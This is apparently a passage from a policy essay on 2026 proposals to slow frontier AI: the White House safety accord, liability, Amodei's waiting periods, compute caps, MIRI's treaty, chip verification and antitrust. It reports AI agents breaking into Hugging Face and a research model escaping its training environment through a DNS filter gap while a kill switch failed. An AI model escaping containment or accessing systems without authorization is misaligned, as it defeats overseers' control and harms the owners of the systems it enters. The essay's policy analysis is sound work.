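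The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they try to hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The risks Mascellino lists include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but not leaks of personal data.

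The whole accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord leaves open turning the measures into law later.

On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external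 auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company could meet every deadline without delaying any model, and it could choose an undemanding auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit or what makes an auditor independent. An auditor might review controls that it helped to design, or agree to leave out the most dangerous systems. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound, because an auditor who examines only the filters on a public chatbot would learn nothing about a prototype in a test environment.

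The internal teams have a different problem: the company may ignore them. Duball mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company ignored them while executives pressed for faster testing. The accord would improve on this by sending such warnings to the board committee. But as Mascellino describes it, neither the internal team nor the auditor has the power to stop a training run.

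### Liability for the damage

Liability works without anyone's approval. A company that has to pay for the harm its models do has a reason to wait whenever waiting costs less than the expected damage. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that reducing the risks will take strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies.

The first important test may be a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs accuse the company of violating California's law against unauthorized access to computers, and argue that it can't use its agents' autonomy as a defence. Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, bars developers and users of AI from using that defence. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its public share offering that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

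Europe's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective model won't have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal files, but not leaked secrets. People can claim compensation for a leak under the GDPR if they can prove that it harmed them.

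The hardest part of holding a developer liable for a privacy leak may be proving where the leak came from. A woman whose diagnosis turns up in a chatbot's answer may not know whether it came from the training data, a web search or a lucky guess. A text that appeared only once in the training data leaves hardly any trace for an expert to find. A break-in by AI agents is easier to trace because the victim's servers and the developer's records show what the agents did. Liability is therefore likely to make developers more careful about containing agents than about protecting privacy.

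It also works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $300 billion of damage. The expected harm to everyone is $3 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion. If a delay would remove the risk and cost the company $2 billion, it would be worthwhile for the public but not for the company. A law could reduce this problem by making developers buy insurance before they train a model. An insurer that had to pay for the damage might well refuse to cover a company that couldn't contain its agents.

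## How could the pace or scale of development itself be limited?

AI companies have so far slowed themselves down by weeks at most. The legally required waiting periods that Anthropic's CEO wants might delay development by several months. A delay of many years would probably require a treaty between the United States and China that limits chips, training and even research. Nearly all of these plans are meant to keep AI under human control, and personal data is rarely a concern in them.

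### Amodei's plan for companies and governments

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps towards a slower pace, which need not come strictly in order:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with about the same access as an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
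- The US and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Without embedded evaluators, rivals have only the company's word that it has slowed down. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally, and evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

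On 30 November Amodei followed with the outline of a federal law in five parts. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The last column of the table lists questions that Congress or a regulator would have to settle before anyone could enforce the law.

| Part of the law | What it would require | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and public reports of serious incidents | How much risk is acceptable |
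| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or organisations they license | Which results justify blocking a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders | Who chooses and pays them |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model helps to improve later ones | What counts as much more capable |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past certain levels of capability without matching safeguards | Where the levels lie, and which safeguards match them |

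No law in Europe or the US today clearly allows a government to block internal training as well as releases. A government with that power could have stopped work on the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face. CyberScoop reports that Amodei would have Congress empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is warranted.

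Amodei wants a fixed procedure for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid disputes, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. He still prefers a government veto to letting companies weigh the public's risk against their own profits.

### How a waiting period would work

The speed limit is the most concrete part of the plan. Amodei accepts some use of AI in AI research. For instance, companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, which he regards as unremarkable. But he thinks no company should attempt what he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without any human taking part or understanding the result.

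One proposal would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work.

A fixed wait has little effect on slow research and a large effect on fast research. If building each generation of models takes *T* days and the wait lasts *w* days, a company can complete at most

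$$\frac{365}{T+w}$$

generations a year, assuming that it can't start on the next one until the wait is over. The table shows the results.

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait between generations would allow at most about four a year, however quickly AI worked, and would give people some time to examine each one.

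The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. A company could also make a series of small improvements, each too small to count as "significantly" more capable. Lifland's forecast generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Even so, in the forecast, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait, the delays are about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

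Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and all progress ceases during each wait, then waiting 14 days per generation gains 84 days in total. He considers this hopelessly inadequate. He also objects that Amodei recommends a longer wait for everyone but won't adopt it alone.

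### Thresholds or a cap on compute

Amodei sees two possible ways to limit the pace of development, the fifth part of the law. A government could limit the compute that companies use for AI research, or it could block models that reach certain capabilities before their safeguards are ready. He is open to both but prefers the second, because it gives companies that want to move faster a reason to invest in safety.

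Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, and companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Setting these thresholds would require a way to measure capability.

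OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way of measuring this progress. Perplexity comes directly from the loss *L*:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. Ten times the compute would lower the loss by 11%, to 1.78, and the perplexity to 5.9, according to the 2020 scaling curve. An inspector could measure this difference, as long as every company used the same test text and corrected for differences in how models split words into tokens.

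But a regulator can't use a perplexity score to judge how smart a model is relative to people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. By that measure, AI surpassed people years ago, when it still couldn't do most office work. Kaplan's objection to using loss also applies to perplexity, which doesn't account for later reinforcement learning either.

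Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because requiring proof of safeguards at each threshold would be a real limit if someone outside the company judged the proof. Downes is right if OpenAI both sets the thresholds and decides when it has met them.

A compute cap avoids arguments about what a model can do. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they divide their compute, and independent auditors to check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% on research to make models more capable, 19% on serving customers, and 4% on other research, such as safety. Under the 15% cap they analysed, most of the compute for capability research would go to other uses. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate implies, a cut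 from 64% to 15% would roughly halve it.

The auditor would have to tell capability research from safety research, and the two overlap. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful to customers. But an auditor can recognize most large training runs, and a mistake about a small project would matter little. Thresholds for capability and safeguards would give companies a better incentive, but tests of both are still too unreliable, so compute caps are the better choice for the next year or two.

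### What OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped so far

Companies have already interrupted some of their work, for the reasons in the table.

| Interruption in 2026 | Trigger | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Followed the Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | Some reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
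| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January | The main training run of its next model |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 November | Filters against misuse were not good enough | Until they improve | General release of new frontier models |

Axios reported OpenAI's August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, four weeks after the company disclosed the break-in. The September pause followed another escape, in which OpenAI's kill switch failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses.

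During that pause OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those engineers write for nuclear power stations. OpenAI admits this is an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

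*Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out OpenAI's later rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release. These rules could delay a dangerous model, but OpenAI both writes and enforces them.

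*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training mainly to gain time to guard its weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei may extend the delay in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Separately, Anthropic limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

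Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both may be right, because a company can lose customers over a six-week delay even though its researchers keep working and can improve existing models. The better test of the delay is whether Anthropic's weights are harder to steal in January.

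### A pause followed by a treaty

Lifland, who wants a pause followed by talks with China, names two agreements the negotiators could aim for, the AI Futures Project's own Plan A and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. People could keep using the models they already have.

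The limit is very strict. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a thousandth of the computation now used to train the leading models. Google's PaLM, from 2022, would have exceeded it.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a registered place that inspectors could monitor. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen would therefore need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small group with unregistered chips could not do so quickly.

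The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Without these restrictions, better training methods would soon make the compute limit obsolete. If such methods tripled the efficiency of training every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after six years what takes about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. But a ban on research has serious drawbacks. A method that lets a hospital train a small model cheaply may also help someone train a dangerous one, and officials would have to decide which papers people may write.

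### Can anyone check that the others have slowed down?

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a coordinated pause drew loosely on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. Under the 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's governments destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors could count the missiles, which could not be used again once destroyed. Weights and training methods are much harder to count, because a government can delete a file in front of an inspector and keep a copy.

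Chips are physical objects, like missiles, so most plans for verification start with them. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips in data centres should save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training. A developer would declare what each run was for, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched the snapshots. Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If 1% of the chips in a data centre were doing undeclared work, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them 95% of the time.

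This works only if inspectors know where the chips are. The table shows how many H100s a country would have to hide to complete a run in one year, and roughly how much power they would use, including cooling.

| Secret training run | Chips needed for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 800 | 1 megawatt |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 80,000 | 110 megawatts |

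Satellites and electricity records could probably reveal 80,000 chips, but probably not 80, which would fit in an ordinary office building. China alone has millions of AI chips, according to the CSIS forecast. Stricter limits are harder to verify, and MIRI's would require governments to track nearly every advanced chip from the factory onwards. A looser agreement covering only the largest training runs would be much easier to enforce, and might still remain effective for several years if progress continued to depend on large amounts of compute.

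Secret research would be the hardest thing for inspectors to detect. A mathematician can work on a better training method with a pencil, and nobody would need chips until it was time to test the method. Governments would have to rely partly on spies and whistleblowers.

### Is a joint slowdown legal?

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If four bakeries agreed to bake less bread, the price would rise and customers would suffer. An agreement among AI companies to postpone better chatbots looks rather similar.

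On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the plaintiffs treat the company leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of the agreement. The plaintiffs will need more evidence than that, since American courts don't infer a conspiracy merely because competitors act or talk alike, and companies may generally lobby together for new laws.

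An actual agreement between the companies would be legally risky even if their motives were good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. There is good reason for this strictness, because a joint slowdown can make the public less safe. In 1969, for example, the US government accused the big carmakers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduce smog.

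Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. It cites Anthropic's statement that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

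A company that slows down alone runs no antitrust risk, and neither do companies that all obey the same law. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle mainly to voluntary agreements between companies, which is a good reason for Congress to set the rules itself.

### Do the leaders mean it?

Some critics think the companies want to protect their position. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's June proposal was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, which is some evidence against his view. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so the delay doesn't seem to have worried investors.

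Amodei's law would restrict the leading companies more than small ones, since it exempts everyone far from the frontier. But the details of a slowdown could favour whoever is ahead. Suppose one company has a million chips and another has 250,000. If each may use 15% for capability research, they get 150,000 and 37,500, and the larger one keeps its fourfold advantage. If the law instead limited every company to 37,500 chips for this research, the smaller one could catch up. Legislators who worry about entrenching the leaders should consider the choice between a percentage and a fixed cap before they consider anyone's motives.

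Other critics accept that the leaders are sincere but think they ask for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company draws others into a race towards superintelligence while trying to set them a good example. But he agrees with Amodei that federal law should let states go further and should not shield companies from liability. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop without waiting for anyone. Whether stopping would reduce the danger would depend on how competitors responded, but it would show the public more clearly than a 14-day wait how serious the company thinks the danger is.

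### How little of this concerns privacy

Better protection for weights would indirectly protect any personal data stored in them. Otherwise the proposals of 2026 do little for privacy, and some could make it worse. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. People would presumably have many more conversations with existing models and share more personal information with them.

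A strict limit on compute would also constrain private training, which needs a lot of compute. MIRI's treaty would cap training runs at about three times the size of VaultGemma's, and might restrict research into making private training more efficient.

The table compares the main proposals. The last row, from the 2023 version of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' paper, is the only one that gives privacy as a main reason.

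| Proposal | What it limits | Trigger | Enforcer | Status | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | A significantly more capable model | Federal agency | Proposed; 14-day trial at Anthropic | Security: loss of control |
| Amodei: pacing | Training and deployment | Capability without matching safeguards | Federal agency | Proposed | Security: misuse and loss of control |
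| OpenAI: evolving limits | Capability relative to people | Successive thresholds | Shared standards, enforcer to be settled | Proposed | Human control |
| OpenAI: safety documents | Frontier reinforcement learning | Each training run | The company | Early guidelines | Security: misaligned models |
| Dean and Larsen: compute cap | Share of compute for capability research | A fixed date | Government, with outside auditors | Proposed | Loss of control |
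| Lifland: pause and negotiate | Research on more capable models | Immediate | US government, then a treaty | Proposed | Loss of control |
| MIRI: draft treaty | Training compute, chips and research | 10²⁴ FLOP for training | Coalition led by the US and China | Draft | Extinction, misuse and war |
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues: moratorium | Deployment and sale | A large model without a certificate | Independent agency | Proposed | Privacy, security and discrimination |
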